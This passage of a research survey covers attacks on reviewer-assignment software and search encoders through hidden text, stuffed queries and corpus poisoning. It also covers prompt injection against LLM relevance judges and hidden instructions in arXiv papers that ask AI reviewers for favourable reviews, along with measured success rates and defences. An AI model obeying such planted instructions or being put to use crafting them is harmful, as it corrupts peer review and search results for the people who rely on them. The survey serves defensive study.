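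The number of changed words ranged from 9 to 22,621. Choosing all five reviewers took a median of 5,968 changes, more than three quarters of the length of an average paper. A simpler attack, which drew words from the wanted reviewer's topics without considering rivals, succeeded 92% of the time and needed 1,652 words to select a reviewer. Avoiding words that also help the rivals therefore more than halved the number of changes needed.

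The results were almost the same for a second conference, the 2020 USENIX Security Symposium, with 120 reviewers and 24 papers.

### Using only changes that readers can see

An author who avoids hidden text can make fewer changes, because too many odd sentences or spelling mistakes would annoy reviewers. Eisenhofer and colleagues allowed up to 25 real and 5 adapted bibliography entries, 25 synonyms, 20 spelling mistakes and about 10 words inserted through generated sentences. Within these limits, 40.75% of the attacks succeeded. Quadrupling the limits raised the success rate to 67.13%, though a paper with 80 spelling mistakes would stand out.

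These rates probably overstate what an ordinary author could do. The attacker still had full access to the model, and the test included only goals that needed at most 1,000 changed words.

Lookalike letters raised the success rate only from 40% to 45% in one run that Eisenhofer and colleagues published for checking their results. Lookalikes can only remove words, as in the attacks on toxicity classifiers, and selecting a reviewer usually requires adding some. Replacement text can both add and remove words, and it raised the rate to 100%.

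### Attacking without access to the system

A real author can't query the conference's model before submitting. But conferences publish the names of their committee members, and most of the members' papers are easy to find, so an author can train a substitute model on those papers.

Randomness in LDA's training happens to make this attack harder. Two models trained on the same papers can rank reviewers differently, so a paper tuned to one may fail against the other. Eisenhofer and colleagues therefore tuned each paper to work against up to eight substitute models at once. This black-box attack selected the wanted reviewer in up to 90% of cases and rejected an unwanted one in up to 81%. Of 100 papers tuned to select a reviewer, 96 succeeded against at least four of eight separately trained target models, but only 34 against all eight.

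Keeping secret which publications the conference uses wouldn't help much. The attacks succeeded 78.0% of the time when the substitute models and the target were trained on the same papers, and 82.8% of the time when they had no training papers in common. Models trained on the same papers differ by chance about as much as models trained on different ones.

However, the median number of changed words rose from 1,990 with one substitute to 7,556 with eight, nearly the length of the average paper. No author could make that many changes in plain sight, and these attacks relied on unlimited changes to the file format. The study has no result for an attacker who lacks access to the model and also avoids hidden text. Such an attacker should expect to do worse than the 40.75% achieved with full access, and much worse than the 90% achieved with unlimited hidden text.

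### Whether reviewers notice

Eisenhofer and colleagues asked 21 security researchers to write a short review of one paper each, without telling them that some papers had been altered. Twelve got a paper with changes in wording or encoding, and nine got an original. After the reviews, the team asked each researcher to rate, from 1 to 5, whether someone had manipulated the paper.

One of the twelve altered papers got a suspicion rating of 4, and none got a 5. The reviewer who gave the 4 cited missing references and repetition, neither of which came from the attack. This reviewer noticed the spelling mistakes and generated sentences but took them for poor writing. Two of the nine original papers also raised suspicion. The altered papers got similar ratings to the originals on the other questions, including organisation and clarity.

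The study used only twelve altered papers, so its result can't rule out that reviewers would catch as many as a third of such papers. Fifteen of the participants were PhD students, and seven had never written a review, so an experienced committee might notice more. On the other hand, the team prompted the participants to think about manipulation, which conferences don't normally do.

### Reading the page instead of the file

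Eisenhofer and colleagues then replaced pdftotext with OCR. The attacks that used lookalike letters or replacement text failed completely, but the visible changes in wording worked as well as before.

OCR took an average of 56 seconds per paper, 400 times as long as pdftotext, which took 0.14 seconds. At that speed, one computer would need about 47 hours to process a conference's 3,000 submissions, and fifty computers sharing the work evenly would need under an hour. That delay is acceptable even for organisers who have two days to assign reviewers. OCR would also block the only kind of change that made the attack reliable.

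Eisenhofer and colleagues also suggest flagging unusual font encodings, removing comment boxes from the files, and checking bibliography entries against online databases. The bibliography check could catch the few entries that the attack alters by inserting extra words, but not the irrelevant citations of real papers, which make up most of the entries the attack may add.

### Why small changes have little effect on a topic model

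Eisenhofer and colleagues describe LDA as relatively robust compared with neural classifiers, where changing a few words can be enough to produce the wrong answer. LDA estimates each topic's share of a paper, so a single word has little effect. In a paper of 7,649 words, reassigning one word to another topic changes a topic's share by about 0.013 percentage points. A classifier with learned weights doesn't limit a word's influence in this way, which is why nine good words were enough to defeat Lowd and Meek's maximum entropy filter.

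Some of the apparent robustness may be due to length, though. According to Zhou and colleagues, most earlier attacks on language software altered single sentences, where changing one word alters a large part of the input. The two words that shifted the topic of the murder story would have had much less effect in a full paper. The search is also slower because the attacker can't calculate which changes would help, as one can with a neural network. But it still took only about seven minutes, so that is a weak defence.

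*A Gold Standard Dataset for the Reviewer Assignment Problem* (Stelmakh, Wieting and colleagues, 2023) reports that real conferences often compare only titles and abstracts, so text hidden elsewhere in the file would not affect the assignment. But if the 9% figure carried over to abstracts, selecting a reviewer would take only about 18 changed words in an abstract of 200. None of these studies tested whether it does.

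Unlike language models, LDA also ignores how an author phrases a claim. In *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community* (2026), rewriting only the abstract, about 3.5% of a paper's text, raised the ratings that language models gave the whole paper. The strongest version of that attack succeeded about 38% of the time.

### What the simulation leaves out

Real conferences may not use LDA. Eisenhofer and colleagues treat Autobid as a stand-in for the Toronto Paper Matching System (TPMS), which they call the de facto standard and describe as using LDA. But in *The Toronto Paper Matching System*, Charlin and Zemel (2013) say they routinely used word counts and present LDA as an alternative. In their tests, the two methods ranked reviewers similarly, and word counts produced slightly better assignments.

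The word-count version may be easier to mislead. It scores a reviewer by adding up, for every word in the paper, the logarithm of how often that word occurs in the reviewer's publications. If "soil" is ten times as common in one reviewer's work as in another's, each use of it adds ln(10), or about 2.3, to the first reviewer's lead over the second, and twelve uses add about 28. Twelve hidden copies of a word that is ten times as common in the second reviewer's work would cancel that lead. Every copy counts in full, as it did in the spam filter POPFile. Eisenhofer and colleagues reported their findings to the developers of both TPMS and Autobid but could test only Autobid, because TPMS's code isn't public.

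Eisenhofer and colleagues discount the 2017 attack by Markwood's team because its target, latent semantic indexing, isn't used in systems like TPMS. But Li and Hou report in *The New Automated IEEE INFOCOM Review Assignment System* that INFOCOM used latent semantic indexing in 2015 and 2016. Many machine learning conferences now compare embeddings, which colluding authors can also exploit, according to *Vulnerability of Text-Matching in ML/AI Conference Reviewer Assignments to Collusions*.

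The main simulation also gives each paper its five highest-scoring reviewers, regardless of their other assignments. In a real assignment, a reviewer may already have a full load or a conflict of interest. Eisenhofer and colleagues tested part of this by adding between 200 and 1,000 competing submissions and limiting each reviewer to ten papers. The success rate fell slightly as submissions increased. The attacker can compensate by raising the wanted reviewer's score further above the others, but that requires changing more words.

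The larger omission is probably that people also help choose reviewers. At many conferences, reviewers bid for the papers they want, and senior committee members choose some reviewers themselves. According to Charlin and Zemel, the software assigned one reviewer per paper at the machine learning conference ICML in 2012, and the responsible committee member assigned the other two. An author working alone can't control the bids or the committee's choices, so the 99.7% success rate overstates the chance of getting a particular reviewer.

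Bidding can make the attack easier for an author who is colluding with the reviewer. The reviewer bids for the paper, and the altered text makes the match look justified. *Looking for Bidding Teammates* (2026) argues that the two manipulations reinforce each other, because a higher text score makes a dishonest bid more likely to succeed.

Organisers can't easily tell such a match from an ordinary mistake, because matching software often misjudges reviewers' expertise. Stelmakh and colleagues asked 58 researchers how well qualified they were to review papers they had recently read, then checked whether the software ranked the papers in the same order. Depending on the method, the software put 12% to 30% of the easy pairs of papers in the wrong order, and 36% to 43% of the hard pairs.

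A conference can limit the damage from manipulated papers without detecting them, by assigning reviewers partly at random. If the organisers cap the chance of any particular match at 50%, an author who gets the wanted reviewer to the top of the ranking will still miss that reviewer at least half the time. According to *Looking for Bidding Teammates*, such caps reduce assignment quality by 5% to 15%. They also limit attacks that visibly change the wording, which OCR can't stop, though a rejected author can submit the paper elsewhere and try again.

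## Embedding models in reviewer matching and search

Conferences and search services that compare embeddings use an encoder, a neural network that turns a whole abstract or web page into a single list of numbers, the embedding. The effect of a hidden phrase on the embedding depends on how the encoder combines the words.

### From many words to one vector

An encoder looks up a starting vector for each token. Its layers then adjust each vector to fit the surrounding tokens, so "plant" gets a different vector next to "soil" than next to "turbine". To get one vector for the whole text, the encoder merges the token vectors or chooses one of them, a step called pooling. As Li, Eustratiadis and colleagues (2026) explain in *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers*, encoders built on BERT usually average the token vectors or use the vector of a special marker token. Encoders built on newer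 language models usually use the last token's vector, because each vector in such a model reflects only the text up to that token, so only the last one covers the whole text.

The simplest case is a plain average with no adjustment for context. Suppose every gardening word has the vector (1, 0) and every energy word has (0, 1), so that the two topics have a cosine similarity of 0. If a share h of a page's words are hidden energy words, the average is (1 − h, h), and its similarity to the energy topic is

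cosine = h / √((1 − h)² + h²)

| Hidden words added to 1,000 visible ones | Share of the text | Cosine with energy | Cosine with gardening |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9% | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| 250 | 20% | 0.24 | 0.97 |
| 500 | 33% | 0.45 | 0.89 |
| 1,000 | 50% | 0.71 | 0.71 |

The fifty hidden copies of "solar energy" therefore barely change the gardening page's embedding. The result changes if the software splits the page into chunks and averages the token vectors within each one, as the system in *When Poison Fails After Retrieval* (2026) does. If all 100 hidden words fall into one 200-word chunk, that chunk has a cosine of 0.71 with energy, while the whole page has 0.10.

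Real encoders differ from this example in three ways. Context changes the token vectors, so a phrase can have more or less influence than its share of the words. Token vectors also differ in length, and longer ones affect the average more. And unrelated texts don't reliably have a cosine of 0. *GASLITEing the Retrieval* (Ben-Tov and Sharif, 2024) compared search queries with unrelated offensive statements. The average cosine was 0.02 for the encoder MiniLM and 0.69 for E5. Adding copies of the query to the statements raised the averages to 0.62 and 0.88. On average, E5 scored unrelated text higher than MiniLM scored text stuffed with the query. A cosine therefore means little by itself, and an attacker's document only has to score higher than the others scored by the same encoder.

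### Two ways to steer a paper to a reviewer

In *Vulnerability of Text-Matching in ML/AI Conference Reviewer Assignments to Collusions*, Hsieh, Raghunathan and Shah attacked SPECTER, an encoder that large machine learning conferences such as NeurIPS and ICML use to match reviewers with submissions. Its developers trained it to give similar embeddings to papers that cite each other. The matching software embeds only a submission's title and abstract, then computes the cosine similarity with each paper in the reviewer's archive, which by default holds the reviewer's ten most recent papers. The reviewer's score is either the average of these similarities or the highest one. Organisers generally prefer the highest because it has produced more accurate matches.

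Authors usually type the title and abstract into a web form, which the software reads. Reviewers read the PDF more carefully than the form, and the two abstracts can differ, so an author can show software and people different texts without hiding any text.

In the attack, an author and a reviewer work together. The reviewer removes every paper from the archive except the one most similar to the submission. The author then adds a sentence to the abstract that mentions the reviewer's subject as background, and includes up to ten words from the reviewer's paper. These words can change meaning. For example, one abstract used the mathematical term "manifold" to mean "a great deal".

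Hsieh and colleagues simulated the attack with 3,218 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2023 and 7,900 of its reviewers. They chose reviewers who ranked low for a paper. OpenReview, the platform that many of these conferences use, sets the score to zero for reviewers below the top 100, so a reviewer ranked 101st would almost never get the paper. The language model GPT-4 made all the changes to the abstracts without human help.

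| Reviewer's rank before the attack | Ranked first afterwards | Ranked in the top five afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 90% | 98% |
| 101 | 74% | 93% |
| 501 | 60% | 83% |
| 1,001 | 48% | 67% |

These jumps are possible because scores decline slowly after the few reviewers who are exceptionally similar to a paper, so a modest gain moves a reviewer past hundreds of others. The attack worked about as well when a person checked every edit to keep the abstract coherent and true to the paper. In 25 such attempts with reviewers ranked 101st, 92% of the reviewers ended in the top five.

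Each half of the attack is much weaker alone. Pruning the archive without changing the abstract moved 41% of the reviewers ranked 101st into the top five. Rewriting the abstract without pruning the archive moved 49% of them into the top five when the software used the highest cosine similarity, and 32% when it used the average.

Averaging cosine similarities only helps if reviewers can't prune their archives, because when one paper is left, the average is the same as the highest score. A minimum archive size prevents this. Hsieh and colleagues found that success fell as they made reviewers keep two, five or ten papers, and in their instructions for reproducing the study they describe the rates at ten papers as low. A minimum also makes it harder for honest reviewers who have changed fields to get the software to ignore their old work.

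They also suggest using the 75th percentile of the cosines as a compromise between the two scores. Suppose nine of a reviewer's ten papers have a cosine of 0.60 with a submission, and an author has raised the tenth to 0.90. The highest cosine is 0.90 and the average is 0.63, but the 75th percentile is still 0.60. The attacker would have to raise the cosines of several papers to change it.

Because SPECTER's weights are public, colluders can run it themselves and test drafts against the previous year's reviewers, without knowing who is reviewing this year. A reviewer's rank among the 2022 reviewers predicted their rank among the 2023 reviewers well, with correlations between 0.62 and 0.93. This makes the attack easier to prepare than the one on topic models, where the attacker had to train substitute models.

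Manipulation of abstracts is also hard to prove. Fifty-eight researchers who did not know the purpose of the study wrote 116 short reviews of papers with altered or merely paraphrased abstracts. They called the abstract inconsistent with the paper in 24% of the reviews of altered papers and 6% of the others, but none suspected manipulation. Real colluders could make the changes harder to notice by editing the rest of the paper to match, which the study did not do.

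The simulation ignores conflicts of interest and limits on reviewers' workloads, so a place in the top five doesn't guarantee an assignment. According to the team's poster, OpenReview has since built in safeguards and leading conferences have used them, but Hsieh and colleagues give no figures for how well the safeguards work.

### Planting a query in an unrelated passage

An attacker targeting a search engine can change only the documents, and so has less to work with than one colluding with a reviewer. In *Illusions of Relevance*, Tamber and Lin tested what such an attacker could achieve on MS MARCO, a collection of 8.8 million web passages averaging about 58 words. For each search query, they picked unrelated passages at random, put the query at the start one, two or three times, and checked whether the modified passage ranked in the top five of the whole collection.

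Tamber and Lin tested five encoders and four rerankers. A reranker is a slower model that reads the query and a passage together and scores the pair. Search services use it to reorder the best results from a faster method. The rerankers scored the planted passage alongside the top 100 passages from BM25. The last column shows the results when Tamber and Lin replaced the unrelated passage with random words.

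| Model | Type | One copy | Two copies | Three copies | Three copies, random words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BGE-base | Encoder | 1.6% | 28.5% | 42.9% | 74.6% |
| BGE-large | Encoder | 1.4% | 19.6% | 34.0% | 73.4% |
| E5, fine-tuned for search | Encoder | 0.0% | 31.3% | 46.8% | 53.4% |
| E5, not fine-tuned | Encoder | 18.4% | 28.7% | 37.5% | 72.2% |
| Arctic | Encoder | 4.3% | 34.8% | 42.5% | 63.3% |
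| MiniLM | Reranker | 36.9% | 49.1% | 50.9% | 48.0% |
| MonoT5-base | Reranker | 26.6% | 51.8% | 61.2% | 65.6% |
| MonoT5-large | Reranker | 25.6% | 48.9% | 57.1% | 72.8% |
| RankT5 | Reranker | 8.5% | 34.6% | 42.5% | 51.8% |

With most of these encoders, one copy of the query had almost no effect, and adding a second produced most of the effect. Under BM25, by contrast, the first copy of a word adds the most to the score.

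The averaging example doesn't explain the success rates. MS MARCO queries average about six words, so one, two and three copies make up roughly 9%, 17% and 24% of the text, which under averaging would give cosines of 0.10, 0.20 and 0.30. A passage entirely about the query would have a cosine near 1 and should rank far higher. Since the planted passages outranked nearly all 8.8 million others in up to 47% of cases, the encoders must give the repeated query far more influence than its share of the words.

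Random words gave even higher rates with every encoder and most of the rerankers. Tamber and Lin suggest this is because a meaningless passage has no subject of its own to compete with the query. Visible gibberish would put off readers, but an altered font can disguise it.

Inserting the query at the start of a text usually worked better than inserting it in the middle or at the end. With MonoT5-base, one copy put the text in the top five in 26.6% of cases when placed at the start and 3.7% when placed at the end. The E5 encoder without fine-tuning was an exception, with 18.4% at the start and 37.3% at the end. Inserting only the query's keywords was less effective than inserting the whole query. With BGE-base, three copies of the keywords gave a rate of 19.4%, less than half the rate for the whole query.

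The rates also vary with the subject. In SciFact, a collection of scientific abstracts where the queries are claims to check, a single copy put an unrelated passage into BGE-large's top five in 42.3% of cases, compared with 1.4% on MS MARCO.

Documents already on topic gain the most. Tamber and Lin took the passage that ranked fifth for a query and added the query once at the start. The passage moved to first place in 54.6% of cases with BGE-large and 71.1% with MonoT5-large. A page already on the first screen of results would therefore gain more from one hidden sentence than an unrelated page would.

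Adding a reranker doesn't reliably repair the ranking. *From Association to Causation* (2026) reports a test of a 568-million-parameter reranker on eight small sets of documents, each with one document that answered the query and two that only repeated its keywords. The reranker improved the right document's average rank from 2.88 to 2.63, and the stuffed documents stayed near the top, with an average rank of 2.06. Eight sets are too few for a precise estimate, but the result agrees with Tamber and Lin's.

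### Foreign sentences in relevant passages

Tamber and Lin also reversed the attack. They took the passage that a model ranked highest for a query and inserted an unrelated sentence, as someone might slip an advert into a useful article. An inserted sentence of average length makes up about a fifth of the resulting passage.

These passages kept most of their rank, especially when the foreign sentence came last. With the sentence at the end, the passage stayed in BGE-base's top five in 59.6% of cases and in RankT5's in 97.3%. With the sentence at the start, the figures were 34.2% and 74.4%. Like the results for planted queries, this suggests that the opening of a passage counts most. A second foreign sentence at the start cut BGE-base's figure to 16.1%. The altered passage sometimes outranked the original, and with the fine-tuned E5 encoder it ranked first 23.1% of the time.

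LLM judges showed nearly the opposite weakness. Tamber and Lin asked OpenAI's GPT-4o and the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1 to rate passages from 0 to 3. Planted queries hardly ever worked on GPT-4o, which gave the top rating to at most 0.2% of the unrelated passages, and repeating the query didn't help. Llama was nearly as resistant, except that it gave a 2 or 3 to 22.3% of the random-word passages that ended with the query's keywords.

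When a relevant passage began with a foreign sentence, GPT-4o still gave the passage the top rating in 53.2% of cases and a 2 or 3 in 97.9%. Two foreign sentences raised these rates slightly, to 55.7% and 99.0%. Unlike the encoders, GPT-4o was more lenient when the sentence came first than when it came last. The share of top ratings was 41.4% with offensive sentences and 63.1% with harmless sentences of similar length.

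Some of this leniency follows from the instructions. The rating scale describes a 2 as a passage whose answer may be "hidden amongst extraneous information", which fits a good passage with an advert in it. Only the top rating, for passages "dedicated to the query", is clearly wrong for such a passage. But anyone who uses the ratings to decide which passages to show people will let the advert through with a 2 as well.

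Tamber and Lin instructed GPT-4o to give a 0 to passages with harmful, irrelevant content and to withhold the top rating from passages with unrelated material. On one set of queries, the share of passages with a random foreign sentence that got the top rating fell from 42.5% to 9.8%, but the share rated 2 or 3 fell only from 96.6% to 89.5%. For passages with offensive sentences, the share rated 2 or 3 fell from 76.9% to 16.9%. Across passages in general, the average gap between GPT-4o's ratings and people's grew from 0.56 to 0.64 points.

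### Detectors trained on planted text

The other defence Tamber and Lin tested was a classifier that removes manipulated passages before anyone searches the collection. They trained two on MS MARCO passages with planted queries, keywords and sentences. The planted sentences were random for one classifier and offensive for the other.

On MS MARCO, the first classifier missed less than 1% of the passages with random foreign sentences and wrongly flagged 1.2% of ordinary passages. At that rate, it would wrongly flag about 106,000 of 8.8 million ordinary passages, while the attack needs only one planted passage. The classifier did worse on unfamiliar material, missing 8.9% of the passages with random foreign sentences in a collection of research papers about COVID-19.

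The second classifier had a false positive rate of 12.6% on FiQA, a collection of financial questions and answers, which would remove about 7,300 of its 57,638 passages. Tamber and Lin suspect that the classifier mistook the coarse language of ordinary users for planted abuse. It also missed about a quarter of the random foreign sentences on MS MARCO and 11.6% of the planted queries on SciFact, although it had the same training on planted queries as the first classifier. Operators should measure such a detector's false positive rate on their own documents, since the rate on the training collection predicts it poorly.

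### Passages optimised for one encoder

An attacker with a copy of the encoder can use a more refined method than repeating a query. They can calculate which word changes would bring a passage closer to the query, make the best ones, and repeat the process. Researchers call planting such passages corpus poisoning.

Ben-Tov and Sharif built a strong version of this attack and tested it on nine popular encoders with MS MARCO. Each planted passage began with a fixed message, followed by about 100 optimised tokens. When the attacker knew the exact query, the passage ranked first every time on all nine encoders. When copies of the query filled the same space instead, the passage reached the top ten in 31% to 96% of cases, depending on the encoder.

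An attacker usually doesn't know the exact wording of a search, so Ben-Tov and Sharif also targeted whole subjects, such as Harry Potter. They designed passages to match the average embedding of a sample of queries on the subject, then tested them on different queries. Ten passages planted among 8.8 million reached the top ten results for most of the unseen queries on six of the nine encoders. Passages that repeated queries failed this test on every encoder except Contriever. Targeting searches regardless of subject was much harder. A hundred passages reached the top ten for only 5% to 20% of queries on most encoders.

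Contriever is an unusually easy target because it scores passages by the dot product, which, unlike cosine similarity, depends on the vectors' lengths. An attacker can therefore raise the score by making the passage's vector longer as well as by turning it towards the query. Many earlier studies used Contriever, so their success rates don't reliably predict how well the attacks work on encoders that use cosine similarity.

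Newer encoders look safer in some tests. Li, Eustratiadis and colleagues planted 50 optimised passages in collections of millions and measured how often at least one reached the top 20 results for unseen queries on any subject. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that each require several facts, the rate was 99.5% for Contriever, 55.0% for BGE-M3 and 43.8% for Linq, but 11.0% for Qwen3 and zero for GTE. Linq, like Qwen3 and GTE, is built on a large language model, so that design alone doesn't guarantee resistance.

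The low success rates that Li, Eustratiadis and colleagues found may partly reflect a weaker attack with a harder goal, since they used an older optimisation method, shorter passages and a much broader range of queries. With Ben-Tov and Sharif's attack, passages aimed at a known query reached the top ten every time on a small Qwen3 encoder and on another encoder from the GTE family. For queries on a chosen subject, both encoders were about as vulnerable as the average older encoder.

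### Attacks without a copy of the encoder

Passages optimised for one encoder rarely work on another. In every pairing that Li, Eustratiadis and colleagues tried, fewer than 1% of queries returned a planted passage optimised for a different encoder. Keeping the choice of encoder secret would therefore seem to help, though less so for the many search systems that use commercial embedding services, which anyone can pay to query.

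*Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (Chang, Bao and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for getting planted text into search results. It sends candidate texts to the embedding service, keeps those most similar to the target query, and builds new candidates from them. The attacker doesn't need to know the model's inner workings but still has to guess the query. A short opening optimised this way got a planted text into the results almost every time, across 11 collections and eight embedding models, some of them proprietary. It cost as little as $0.21 per target query on OpenAI's models. Putting the query itself in front of the text brought only modest gains, which matches the weak effect of a single copy in Tamber and Lin's tests.

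Hiding a document from search results may require even less access. In *Someone Hid It!*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2026) add a few tokens to a document, as a Wikipedia contributor or forum commenter could, so that searches on its subject no longer find it. The attacker knows neither the encoder nor the queries and chooses the tokens using a substitute model. Embeddings of texts on one topic cluster together, and the added tokens move the document out of its cluster. The researchers report that the same tokens worked against several encoders. Optimised passages failed to transfer, but they had a harder goal. To promote a passage, an attacker has to move it into one small region of the embedding space, whereas moving a document in almost any direction takes it away from that region.

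Search services can combine embeddings with word counts, but an attacker can target both. *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning* (2026) finds that query words in planted documents account for most of the damage to BM25 rankings. Added text could also shift rankings produced by a latent semantic method and by a hybrid that combined two kinds of score.

### Filtering optimised passages

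Optimised text often reads like a jumble of unrelated words, so defenders can try to detect it. Ben-Tov and Sharif measured how predictable each passage was to a language model and removed any passage less predictable than the least predictable legitimate one, so the filter had no false positives on that collection. The filter worked against their basic attack, but when they changed the optimisation to favour predictable wording, or cut the optimised part to ten tokens, the attack kept most of its success. Stripping hidden text before computing the embedding would at least force attackers to leave the added words where readers can see them.

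Another approach is to paraphrase each document before embedding it. *RAGPart & RAGMask* (2025) uses paraphrasing as a baseline, on the reasoning that new wording can break a carefully chosen sequence of words. Paraphrasing would probably do less against a repeated query, whose effect doesn't depend on exact wording. *ProGRank* (2026) instead reorders the results using signals from the encoder, without further training or a second language model. It also cites tests in which attackers weakened many existing defences by adapting to them. A buyer should therefore ask whether a vendor tested its filter against attackers who knew how it worked.

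## Language models as judges

Search companies and researchers increasingly use language models to rate documents, because a model costs far less than a human judge. A document's owner can mislead the model by adding words that make the document look relevant, such as the searcher's query. The owner can also use prompt injection, which means adding text addressed to the model, such as a request for a high score. A filter can detect such a request because it doesn't belong in a document. Query words are harder to filter out because good documents contain them too.

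### Query words in nonsense passages

Tamber and Lin's planted queries hardly ever fooled GPT-4o, but some other models are easier to mislead. *LLMs can be Fooled into Labelling a Document as Relevant* (Alaofi, Scholer and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models made by Anthropic, Cohere, Meta and OpenAI in 2023 and 2024. It used 4,222 web passages that human judges at NIST had already rated from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (perfectly relevant).

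Each model rated passages using three prompts. The basic prompt gave the rating scale and asked for a number. The rationale prompt asked the model to explain its rating first. The utility prompt asked the model to imagine writing a report on the subject and to consider how well the passage matched the query and how trustworthy the passage was.

Most of the models rated passages more generously than people did. The human judges gave a 2 or 3 to 33% of the passages, while GPT-4 with the basic prompt did so for 53% and Cohere's Command-R+ for 84%. The judges agreed with 92% of GPT-4's "irrelevant" labels but only 56% of its "relevant" ones. The passages that GPT-4 wrongly labeled relevant contained 80% of the query's words on average, compared with 69% for those it correctly labeled irrelevant.

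To test whether the query words caused the errors, Alaofi and colleagues made 100-word passages by drawing words at random from a collection of American English. They inserted either the whole query at a random position or each of its words at a separate random position. They did the same with real passages that both the model and the human judges had rated irrelevant. The correct rating was always 0, so they measured error as the average rating, which counts a 3 as three times as bad as a 1.

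With the basic prompt, GPT-4 gave the top rating to about 26% of the random passages that contained the whole query. That is about 14 passages, because the test had only one for each of 53 queries. Those ratings alone would put its average error at 0.78. GPT-4 made fewer such mistakes with the other two prompts, and scattered query words fooled it less often than the intact query. GPT-4o resisted the random passages well, which agrees with Tamber and Lin's result.

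Real passages with planted queries fooled all nine models more than nonsense did, though GPT-4 usually gave them a score of only 1. Search systems had returned these passages for the same queries, so many were probably already close to the subject.

Alaofi and colleagues also tried placing a sentence before each passage to describe it in the words of the top rating. This was less effective than planting the query. The larger models, except Command-R+, gave every random passage a 0. The planted sentence made a claim about the passage but gave the model no instruction, so the result is weak evidence of how the models would respond to a direct order.

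Developers usually check an LLM judge by measuring how often it agrees with people. Judges with higher agreement made smaller errors on the stuffed passages, but the correlation was −0.68, so agreement accounts for less than half of the variation in those errors. The basic prompt scored well on agreement and was still among the easiest to fool. A buyer can easily run a similar test by inserting real queries into nonsense passages and counting how many the judge rates above 0.

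### Planted text in eight languages

Vo, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Multi-Lingual and Keyword Adversarial Injection on LLM Relevance Judgment*, tested newer models and other languages. They used two models that anyone can download, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, and planted text in Arabic, English, Irish, Hebrew, Russian, Swahili, Thai and Vietnamese. They count a rating as a false positive if it is higher than the human judge's.

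They then tried PromptArmor, a defence in which a language model first reads each passage and removes anything it identifies as injected. The table gives the range of false positive rates across the eight languages.

| Planted text | GPT-OSS-20B | GPT-OSS-20B, filtered | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-32B, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19% or 22% | not reported | 23% or 26% | not reported |
| The query | 25–31% | 19–21% | 30–38% | 28–30% |
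| An instruction | 18–69% | 19–25% | 31–62% | 28–30% |
| A reworded query | not reported | 19–23% | not reported | 27–32% |
| Distracting text | not reported | 18–24% | not reported | 28–35% |

The first row has two figures for each model because the paper gives the lower one in its text and the higher one in its table, without explaining the difference. The size of the attack's effect depends on which is used as the baseline. A query planted in English raised GPT-OSS's rate to 27%, which is eight points above the lower baseline but only five above the higher one.

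Instructions had a much larger effect than queries in some languages and no effect in others. An English instruction raised GPT-OSS's rate to 69%, but with a Swahili instruction the rate was 18%, below both baselines. Qwen3 was most vulnerable to the Russian instruction, with a rate of 62%. A filter that searches for English words typical of prompt injection would miss that instruction.

PromptArmor removes instructions well in any language its model can handle, because instructions stand out in an informational passage. A planted query is harder to catch because it looks like part of the subject matter. Vo and colleagues report that the model usually didn't classify such queries as injections and so left them in. When they explicitly told the filter to look for queries, it caught nearly all the exact copies but missed some reworded ones, which suggests that it was matching the wording. Distracting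 text is harder still to catch because it reads like an ordinary passage on a nearby subject.

The filtered rates for planted queries are about as low as those for instructions, which doesn't fit the claim that PromptArmor usually misses queries. These figures may come from the modified filter, but the paper doesn't specify this. It also gives no unfiltered rates for reworded queries and distracting text, so readers can't calculate how much the filter helped against them.

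During filtering, the model also sometimes deleted or changed genuine content when a passage contained no obvious injection. This may be one reason Qwen3's rates stayed above both baselines after filtering, whatever the attack. Vo and colleagues call the study preliminary, and it covers only two fairly small models.

### Hidden instructions in research papers

In July 2025, the newspaper Nikkei Asia reported that 17 preprints on arXiv contained instructions, hidden in white or tiny text, asking language models for favourable reviews. *AI Prompts Trick Academics Into Giving Research Only Positive Comments* (Crouse, 2025) reports that the authors came from 14 institutions in eight countries and that most of the papers were in computer science. The journal Nature separately found 18 such preprints, whose authors listed affiliations with 44 institutions in 11 countries, according to Smithsonian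 magazine's *Some Researchers Are Hiding Secret Messages in Their Papers*.

*Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (Lin, 2026) also found 18 manuscripts with hidden prompts by searching the web for typical phrases. Ten prompts asked for a positive review, in some cases without any criticism. Three told the model to recommend acceptance, and two made both requests. The other three dictated most of the review, listing strengths to praise and trivial faults to mention. Many of the prompts were identical or nearly so, which suggests that authors copied them from one another.

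Lin found no hidden instructions on four other preprint servers or in published papers, but treats the count of 18 as a lower bound because the search could find only phrases Lin thought of. An author can also hide an instruction in the version sent to a conference, where outsiders can't see it, and delete it before posting the preprint.

The authors gave Nikkei's reporters different explanations. One called the practice inappropriate and withdrew the paper, according to Cursor's *Hidden AI prompt in academic papers proves effective*. Another called the text a defence against "lazy reviewers", who weren't supposed to use AI. Lin rejects this explanation because a real trap would ask for something neutral or absurd, such as a review of a different paper. All 18 instructions asked for something that would benefit the author.

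Lin classes hiding such text as a questionable research practice, a category below misconduct, partly to avoid guessing at what each author intended. In 2025 the machine learning conference ICML called it scientific misconduct to hide text intended to win a favourable review, in a statement quoted by the software developer Willison (2025). The organisers compared it to offering a reviewer a bribe, which is wrong even if the reviewer isn't allowed to accept it. They accepted hidden text meant to detect AI-written reviews.

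*LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) reports that ICLR, another machine learning conference, also classifies hidden instructions to language models as misconduct in its 2026 policy. An author who plants a neutral trap might therefore follow one conference's rules and break another's.

Rules on reviewers' use of AI vary too. Lin reports that in July 2025 the publishers Elsevier and Cell Press prohibited AI in peer review, while Springer Nature and Wiley allowed limited use if reviewers disclosed it. Since its 2026 meeting, the AI conference AAAI has given every paper an AI-written review, without a score, alongside the human reviews. Where a conference uses AI openly, an author can't excuse hidden instructions as a way of catching reviewers who break the rules.

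### How much hidden instructions change a review

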